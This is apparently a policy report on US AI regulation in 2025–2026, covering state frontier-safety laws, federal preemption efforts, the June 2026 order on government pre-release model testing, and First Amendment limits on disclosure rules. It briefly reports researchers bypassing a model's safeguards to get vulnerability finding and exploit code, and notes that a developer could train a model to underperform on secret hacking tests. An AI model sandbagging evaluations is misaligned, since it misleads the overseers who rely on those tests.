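The FTC argues in its draft policy statement that a company could be deceiving consumers if it secretly distorts its AI system's answers for ideological reasons. A state law requiring such distortion would be, in words the FTC (2026) quotes, "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The commission's example is Colorado's law, which the state had already repealed by the time the draft drew attention in July (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). A policy statement also gives only the agency's opinion, which courts do not have to accept.

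Even if they did, the argument would not apply to the frontier laws. SB 53 forbids companies from making false statements about catastrophic risk, which is consistent with the FTC's ban on deception. It does not regulate what a company's model says to users.

The White House has also used informal pressure, contacting legislators in Republican-led states to seek changes to AI bills it disliked, according to Axios. This takes little effort, needs no legal authority and can stop a bill before it becomes a law that must be challenged in court. But it is unlikely to work on Democratic governors and legislatures, and Democrats govern all three states with frontier laws.

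### The lawsuits in Colorado and Minnesota

Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado over its AI law on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24, in the first federal challenge to a state AI law. The law required companies to prevent unintentional discrimination by systems used for decisions such as mortgage lending and student admissions. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempted some systems designed to increase diversity.

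Before any judge had ruled on the law, Colorado agreed not to enforce it against xAI until the court decided whether to suspend it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The state then repealed the law. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) notes that Colorado was already considering changes and a further delay, so it is hard to know how much the lawsuit contributed to the repeal.

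It is also unclear whether the task force was involved. The department did not immediately respond when asked, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In June the Associated Press reported that the White House had given no indication that it had carried out its threats to sue states or withhold money (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)). That seems to conflict with the Colorado case, unless joining a company's lawsuit does not count as suing a state.

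In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. It filed a statement of interest, which gives the court the government's view without making the government a party to the case, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The White House had said it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children.

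### Could the government sue over SB 53 or the RAISE Act?

Neither the Justice Department nor any company is publicly known to have challenged either law in court. The amended RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, which may be why no lawsuit against it is known yet.

The argument the department used against Colorado would not work against SB 53, which has nothing to do with race or sex. LawAI, a think tank on AI law, expects the task force to rely mainly on two other grounds suggested in the order. One is the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that stops states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or burdening trade between states too heavily. SB 53 treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states, so effects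 outside California are not enough to defeat a law. A company would have to show that SB 53's burden was excessive, which is difficult when the duty is to publish documents and file a few reports.

The other ground is that existing federal regulations preempt the state law. But Commerce never finished the AI reporting rules that might have conflicted with SB 53, so a preemption claim would have little federal regulation to support it. If a federal rule were issued later, a conflict would be less likely because the state laws have provisions for accepting equivalent federal standards. The remaining argument is based on the First Amendment, which companies have used to challenge other disclosure laws.

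### Congress tries again in 2026

In its March proposal, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy, and to legislate on children's safety, intellectual property and free speech. In the December order, it had already promised that the proposal would spare state laws on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI. The exceptions did not include safety laws for frontier developers.

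On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed plan for replacing those laws, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members of each party supported it. For three years, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would have stopped states from both enforcing existing laws of this kind and writing new ones.

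Unlike the moratorium, the draft would have set federal requirements in place of the state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish frontier AI frameworks much like California's. The frameworks would have covered how developers identify catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights, respond to safety incidents and manage the risks of using models internally. The draft used California's definition of a catastrophic risk but set much higher fines, of up to $1 million a day. A company that left its framework unpublished for 30 days could have owed up to $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for one violation in California.

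Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. A state attorney general could therefore still have sued if a future administration had announced that it would ignore the new disclosure standards. Commerce had been able to suspend the diffusion rule with a press release because nobody else could enforce it.

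According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would also have ended some existing disclosure requirements by preempting California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of a law on marking AI-generated content. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify preemption. Critics also doubted that the preemption would be as narrow as the sponsors said, and the line between developing and deploying a model is hard to draw. For example, SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company releases a model, but much of the report describes tests done during development.

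Democrats put forward more proposals in October. One House member published a draft bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers, and Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework on catastrophic risk, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

By early December, three larger proposals were under consideration, and none would override stronger state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and allow the government to block dangerous ones.

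- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Officials would learn about models mainly through the evaluations.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. A developer that gave officials too little information could therefore find itself unable to release its product.
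- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

All three go well beyond disclosure, though none has become law. An evaluator working inside a company can look for problems that the company has missed or left out of its reports, which no state law currently allows. Trahan's change is striking because six months earlier she had been willing to suspend state laws in exchange for a federal standard.

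### Political money and the midterms

Companies and investors have also spent money on elections to try to shape AI laws. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These announced sums do not show how much either group spent on any race.

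Smaller sums can matter when they are aimed at one legislator. The week the June draft came out, Americans for Responsible Innovation began running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Her later bill left stronger state laws in place. The advertisements may have helped, but she was also hearing from key members of her party who disliked the draft.

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and take over in January. The result is weak evidence about the effect of AI-related campaign spending, since both groups supported candidates from both parties and voters had many other concerns. A Democratic majority is less likely to pass a bill that only blocks state laws, and Trump can veto one that regulates developers heavily. For the next two years, the state laws are probably safer from Congress than they were in 2025, but a strong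 federal disclosure law is not necessarily more likely.

### One national standard or separate state laws?

Supporters of a national standard say that companies cannot cope with dozens of conflicting state laws, and that the burden will slow American firms in their race with China. This argument has some force for AI regulation as a whole, since Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws and nearly 1,000 bills in 2025, on subjects from chatbots to hiring. The argument is much less convincing for frontier safety laws. Three states have them, most of their text is the same, and the revenue threshold exempts startups from the demanding parts.

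A better reason for a federal reporting duty is that the federal government can do more with the information. If a foreign government steals a model's weights, American intelligence agencies and the military need to know about it more than California's disaster agency does. A federal office could also compare incidents nationwide and would not need three separate reports about the same event.

The main argument for leaving states free to act is that Congress has still passed no comprehensive AI law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that states introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including some from Republicans. Illinois lawmakers passed their audit requirement almost unanimously, six months after Trump's order. Another argument is that states can try different rules. The Illinois audits, for example, may show whether outside checks are practical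 before Congress requires them nationally.

States could still use their general consumer laws if Congress preempted their frontier AI laws. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. The June draft would probably have allowed such cases, because consumer laws do not specifically regulate AI development. But a lawsuit, like Alabama's subpoena, is a poor replacement for regular reports.

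A single national standard would leave nothing to fall back on if it failed. If Congress replaced the state laws with a federal reporting requirement and a later Congress repealed it, companies might not have to report to anyone until the states could legislate again. A federal law that set only a minimum would avoid this problem, but companies would have less reason to support it, because they have mainly wanted relief from state laws.

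## 2026: federal access to frontier models without a reporting rule

Less than a year and a half after revoking Biden's order, President Trump signed one that asks AI developers to voluntarily show the government their most capable models before releasing them. But within a month, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had limited a release at the White House's request. The government can now examine some models more closely than the 2023 reporting duties would have allowed, but it has not published any rule on how it gets or uses this access.

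### The order of June 2

The order grew out of concern about Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities. Trump called off a signing planned for May 21, according to the newsletter binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). Officials had considered a 90-day review period but cut it to 30 days, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq.

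The final text of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".

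Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the window for government access is up to 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before its public release. PPC Land (2026) and the law firm King & Spalding both describe the window as up to 30 days before public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that plans to give partners a model on October 1 could give it to the government as early as September 1 or as late as September 30 and still be within the order's terms.

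Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models at all and said that such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

### Anthropic withdraws two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

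Three days later, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Export controls can apply inside the country because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls of this kind.

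In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Amazon researchers had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same code. Most of what is publicly known about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in playing it down.

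Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exporting either model "no longer required" a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day.

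When Anthropic announced the end of the dispute, it promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report significant ways around those safeguards, and share its threat intelligence before publishing it. It also promised staff and computing power for government testing. Anthropic presented these promises as building on nearly two years of cooperation, and there is no public evidence that Commerce demanded them. Still, the dispute ended with Anthropic offering officials regular information that no regulation required.

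Commerce imposed the controls three days after the launch, even though Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before it. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

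OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) described a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI presented its decision as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. It had agreed to the process because it considered this the best way to get a wider release within weeks.

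No known legal order required OpenAI to agree, and there is no public evidence that officials threatened the company. But Fable was still offline when OpenAI made its decision, so the company knew what the government could do to a model that worried officials. That knowledge may have made a threat unnecessary.

### Is this a licensing system?

Some critics saw the order as a licensing system from the start. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post on the right-leaning think tank's website, calls the programme "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its author had argued the same when Trump signed the order, and saw the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

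In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the liberal Center for American Progress in August 2026, Adam Conner argues that the administration now decides what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when companies may release them, though no single step created a licensing regime. His October article on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), lists basic facts that were still unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

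Conner calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the June order, which is fair as a political criticism but doubtful as a legal one. Section 3(c) only limits what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Commerce used its export powers, so the order's promise not to create a licensing system did not prevent the controls.

"Licensing" describes OpenAI's experience well, since officials approved the first customers and then the general release. It fits Anthropic's less well, because the company launched Fable without needing a licence and the government intervened afterwards, which was closer to a product recall. Both cases happened before the framework was finished, so they show how the government used its influence that June but not how the framework works.

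A normal licensing system also has published criteria, a way to apply and usually a way to appeal. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026), published four days before the letter to Anthropic, argued that the June order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability in court. The government has gained much of a licensing authority's power without these constraints. Conner worries that a president could use that power to favour a political party or a friendly company. He gives no evidence that this has happened and accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but outsiders would have trouble detecting such favouritism.

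By late June, some people in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). That is a striking change of mind, given how light the 2023 reporting requirements were.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but would not reveal what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), then sued to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

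The government handed over 132 pages in September. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry who received a copy, wrote that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the list of trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms for joining a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE.

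On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that one is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

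The government cited three FOIA exemptions for the framework, which protect classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and internal deliberations or legal advice. The exemption for deliberations and legal advice is the hardest to justify for a finished document, because courts generally don't let agencies use it to hide policies they are applying. Classification is harder to challenge, since judges usually defer to the government on national security. There is good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to underperform on them, but this is a weaker reason to withhold the rules for taking part.

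### Compared with the 2024 reporting proposal

The quarterly reporting rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 would have answered many of these questions in advance, because BIS had to publish its draft and ask for comments.

| | BIS proposal (2024) | Arrangement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone planning or carrying out training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, and owners of large clusters | Developers that choose to take part, if their models reach a classified threshold for hacking ability |
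| What the government gets | Written answers about training, clusters, weights, security and red-team results | Access to the model itself, and whatever else a company agrees to share |
| Deadlines | Quarterly notices, then 30 days to answer questions | Access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, with no minimum |
| Confidentiality | The DPA restricts publication | The order calls for protections, but the terms are secret |
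| Penalties | Up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison for wilfully refusing to answer | None in the order for staying out, but Commerce can impose export controls, and wilfully breaking those is a crime |
| Court review | Companies could have challenged a final rule | The order creates no enforceable rights, and export control decisions are largely exempt from ordinary lawsuits against agencies |
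| What the public can learn | The rule and its reasons, but not companies' answers | The order, and what companies or journalists reveal |

The 2026 arrangement is better for finding out what a finished model can do, because government testers can try it themselves before its release. In practice the government can also delay the release.

The order is much less useful for finding models that nobody has volunteered. A developer can work out its own training compute, but it cannot know whether a model passes a classified test without asking the NSA. If it doesn't ask, the order gives officials no way to require an answer. Officials also have no general right to the other information that BIS would have collected. And because the order defines covered models by their hacking abilities, it might not cover a model whose main danger is that it could help design a biological weapon.

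Under the 2024 proposal, a company would have known what it had to report and the penalty for refusing. In 2026 it has no duty to share anything, but the government could take its main product off the market with a letter. That threat may secure cooperation better than a $10,000 fine. But it works only while the administration wants to use it, and the next president could revoke the order or stop asking for models. The framework is secret, so the public might not notice. The bills introduced in Congress in autumn 2026 would give government evaluations a firmer basis in statute.

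### Access for outside evaluators

AI companies have also begun giving private evaluators internal access. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so the company wants evaluators to study the confidential material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

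Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

METR will publish its findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). This is a useful safeguard because readers can at least learn whether METR thinks the company is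 hiding something important.

METR's team at Anthropic can see far more than any state office receives under SB 53, and unlike the federal testers, it will publish much of what it finds. OpenAI had set tighter limits when METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face hack that summer.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

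Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks. A bank cannot send its examiners away, because the law gives them the right to be there. But no law requires Anthropic to admit evaluators, so the company could decline to continue the arrangement, and METR could leave if it was unhappy with its access. The public would probably hear about a break, since METR is free to publish, but no government office could order Anthropic to let METR back in.

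## Other disclosure duties under the same pressures

In 2025, the federal government abandoned AI reporting, along with duties to report on climate risk, company ownership and credit union fees. A 1986 duty to report toxic chemicals has survived. The state AI laws also face a constitutional risk, because the First Amendment limits what a government can make a company say.

| Duty | Legal basis | Main opponents | How long it applied | Status |
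|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate disclosures by public companies | Rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 2024 | Republican attorneys general and business groups | Never | Suspended since April 2024, with repeal proposed in June 2026 |
| Company ownership reports | Corporate Transparency Act (2021) and a Treasury rule | Small-business groups, then the Treasury | About 15 months for American companies, with interruptions | Limited to foreign companies by a 2025 rule |
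| Credit union fee reports | Questions on a regulator's quarterly form | The regulator's chairman | One year | Moved into confidential examinations |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (1986) | Industry, and the Environmental Protection Agency in 2006 | Since 1987 | In force |

### The climate rule

The SEC, which regulates public companies, spent almost two years on its climate rule and approved it by 3 votes to 2 on March 6, 2024. The rule would have required companies to disclose climate risks that materially affected their business, and many larger ones to report their greenhouse gas emissions if material. Industry, state attorneys general and campaign groups sued at once, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eighth Circuit Says SEC Must Defend or Revise Climate Risk Disclosure Rule*. The SEC suspended the rule on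 April 4 pending the outcome in court.

The SEC voted on March 27, 2025 to stop defending its climate disclosure rule in court, according to its *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). That July it told the court that it would not reconsider the rule either and asked for a ruling, as Bloomberg Government's *Eighth Circuit Tells SEC to Defend Climate Rules or Fix Them* reported. A defeat in court would have ended the rule without the SEC having to justify a repeal. The judges declined to rule and put the case on hold until the agency either reconsidered the rule or defended it.

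In May 2026 the SEC told the court that it would reconsider the rule after all. On the same day, the challengers asked the judges to strike down the rule without hearing arguments, according to DLA Piper's *SEC published a proposal to formally rescind its landmark 2024 climate-related disclosure* (2026). The SEC published its proposed repeal in June and took comments until August 3. The challengers had not won a ruling on whether the rule was lawful, but they didn't need one because the rule stayed suspended until control of the commission changed.

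The SEC now argues that it had no authority to adopt its climate disclosure rule, and that companies will keep giving investors the information they ask for. Public pension managers replied that this information is not always available without the rule (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). The recent decline in what AI developers publish voluntarily is some reason to side with the pension managers.

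### The credit union fee reports

Credit unions are banks owned by their customers. Federal law requires them to file quarterly financial reports, which their regulator, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), publishes. In early 2024 the NCUA began asking those with more than $1 billion in assets how much they earned from overdrafts and bounced payments. According to GAO's *National Credit Union Administration* (2026), the NCUA added the questions without public comment by telling the White House budget office that the change to the form was not substantive.

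The reports showed that most of these credit unions got between 2% and 5% of their revenue from the fees, but a few got as much as 18% (Harper, *NCUA Board Member Todd M. Harper Statement on Decision to Curtail Collection*). Chairman Kyle Hauptman ended the reports in a press statement on March 3, 2025. He said that publishing the figures had discouraged credit unions from serving low-income communities (NCUA, 2025). The board's two Democratic appointees objected nine days later (regreport.info, *Unilateral decision on blocking credit union reporting of overdraft fees creates rift*, 2025), but the reports still ended.

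The NCUA said it would instead collect the figures during examinations and publish only totals. It can still learn what each credit union charges, but customers and researchers cannot. GAO decided in January 2026 that the change was a rule that the NCUA should have sent to Congress, the same conclusion it later reached about the diffusion rule. A Senate resolution of March 24 would cancel the change, but The Lobby News (2026) listed it as still in committee that spring.

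This is the closest parallel to the 2024 survey of AI developers. In both cases an agency used a broad existing power to ask new questions, and its next leaders could stop asking them without changing the underlying law.

### A statute with an exemption clause

The Corporate Transparency Act should have been harder to undo, because Congress passed it over President Trump's veto, as part of a defense bill in January 2021. The act aims to stop criminals from hiding behind shell companies by requiring companies to tell the Treasury who owns or controls them. The Treasury keeps this information in a confidential database. The Treasury's reporting rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies.

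Small-business groups argued that Congress had no power to make companies report their owners under the Corporate Transparency Act. A federal judge in Alabama agreed in March 2024, and another in Texas blocked the act nationwide that December. The Supreme Court lifted the Texas order in January 2025. By late February, companies again had to report.

On March 2, 2025, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the act against American citizens or companies. Nineteen days later it issued an interim final rule exempting every company formed in the United States. The act allows the Treasury to exempt a group of companies if their reports would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful to law enforcement and national security. The Treasury used this clause to exempt almost every company, though Congress presumably intended only narrow exceptions. A federal appeals court reversed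 the Alabama decision in December 2025 and upheld the act, which by then applied to very few companies.

An agency that can grant exemptions from a statute can therefore weaken it without a repeal. California's SB 53 is better protected because no state agency can change which companies it covers, though an attorney general who disliked the law could still decline to enforce it.

### Why the Toxics Release Inventory has lasted

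Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industrial sites that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report every year how much of it they release into the air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must put the figures in a public database.

The most serious attempt to weaken the inventory came in December 2006, when the EPA let more sites use a short form that left out the quantities. It raised the limit for using the form from 500 to 5,000 pounds of waste a year for most chemicals. Twelve states sued, and in March 2009 Congress restored the old limit through a spending law.

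The inventory has several advantages that the federal AI reports lacked. Congress wrote the duty and the main thresholds into a statute with no expiry date. Citizens can sue a site that fails to report. Publication probably mattered most in 2006, because by then residents, journalists and state officials had used the figures for almost two decades and could see what they would lose. Nobody outside the government had used the answers to the AI survey, so nobody had the same reason to defend it.

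Timing also helped, because the EPA weakened the inventory two years before an election that brought in a president and Congress willing to restore it. A duty that an agency weakens just after an election may stay weak for much longer.

### The European Union and the limits of comparison

The European Union has postponed some duties under its AI Act, but not those most like the American reporting requirements. Since August 2, 2025, the act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission, which gained the power to fine them in August 2026. The EU delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August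 2027 to August 2028. The delayed rules cover far more companies, and the technical standards meant to help them comply were late. The EU's institutions had to amend the act to change those dates, which no single official could have done.

These cases are too few and too different to show how often disclosure duties fail. This section includes the inventory because it lasted, and a search for forgotten reporting laws of the 1980s would find more failures. The three American failures are also not independent, because the decisive step in each came in March 2025 under the same new administration.

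The other disclosure duties count against the idea that AI reporting was unusually fragile. AI reporting ended sooner than the others after the change of president, as one would expect of a duty that depended on an executive order. The ownership reports also show that an act of Congress is not enough by itself to keep a reporting duty in force. The small sample is not a strong objection to this point, because a single counterexample is sufficient.

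### What a government can make a company say

The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. A court's first step is to decide how strictly to examine the law:

- **Strict scrutiny** applies to most compelled speech. The state must have a compelling reason and choose a narrowly tailored way to pursue it, and laws usually fail.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without demanding much more than necessary.
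- **The *Zauderer* test**, from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, applies to factual and uncontroversial information about what a company sells. The requirement only has to be reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome.

A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and the state published the reports. Elon Musk's X sued. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that these reporting requirements were probably unconstitutional. The court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, because it reasoned that a company cannot say what it counts as hate speech without taking a position on a contested question.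 California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the requirements.

On November 9, 2026, the same court drew a similar distinction between California's two climate disclosure laws. The first, SB 253, covers companies with over $1 billion in revenue. The judges let the state require reports on emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys. They treated the figures as commercial speech, comparing them to "product warnings in capital markets", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The first reports were due the next day.

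But the court found that the state probably cannot require companies to report emissions by their suppliers and customers. A company would have to collect those figures from others or estimate them, and the judges thought the figures were too remotely connected to investors' decisions.

The second law, SB 261, would have made companies disclose the financial risks they face from climate change. The court found that the whole law probably fails. Companies would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court saw these as value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject.

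The decision is preliminary, and one of the three judges dissented in part. A lower court must also decide whether the lawful part of SB 253 can stand without the rest, and the whole law could be struck down if it can't.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The first big test for AI disclosure is xAI's lawsuit over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their systems. The law lists 12 topics for the summary, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. It applies regardless of company size or training compute. The state expects only a high-level description, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). OpenAI's summary names broad sources such as public material, partners and users.

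Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argues that California is compelling it to speak and that the court should apply strict scrutiny. It also calls the law too vague and a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It says even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect.

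California replies that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems and understand their biases. S.T.O.P., an anti-surveillance group, compares them to an ingredient label. The state also says that xAI has not identified a single trade secret it would have to reveal, which is a strong answer given that competitors have met the duty in such general terms. xAI makes a better point when it asks where the state's power to require disclosure ends, since a state that can demand 12 facts in the name of informing customers could presumably demand 50. A judge pressed California's lawyer on this question.

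A district judge applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, so developers must still comply.

The climate decision probably helps California. Ninth Circuit panels normally follow the court's earlier published rulings, and what data a developer trained on, like how much a company emits, is a fact about its own operations. But the panel could distinguish the two cases, because the judges in the climate case tied emissions to investment decisions, while California defends AB 2013 mainly as help for consumers.

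Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI could also undermine SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. It quotes two defenders of the law who expect California to win but worry about how much damage a loss would do. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would do less damage, particularly to the frontier laws, which let developers redact trade secrets. The Ninth Circuit's decision would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, though they might find it persuasive.

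### Which parts of the frontier laws are exposed

On these precedents, the safest duties are those to disclose facts about the company or its model. Examples are the release date and intended uses in a transparency report, the ownership statements in New York and Illinois, and the date and description of an event in an incident report. The ban on false statements also looks fairly safe, because it does not require a company to say anything new, and governments have long punished commercial deception.

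The duty to assess catastrophic risk is more exposed to legal challenge. A large developer must publish a summary of its conclusions. Like SB 261, this requires a prediction about an uncertain and politically disputed danger. A trade group dismissed SB 1047 as based on science fiction, and a company could argue in court that California is forcing it to take the opposite side of that dispute.

California could reasonably reply that the assessments concern the developer's own product and that many of them rest on tests with measurable results, such as whether a model can find software flaws. SB 53 also lets developers choose their own methods and conclude that the risk is low. A court might therefore uphold the duty to publish test results but reject the duty to explain how dangerous the model is. Legislators could reduce this legal risk by asking for more facts and fewer opinions, which would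 also make the documents easier to check.

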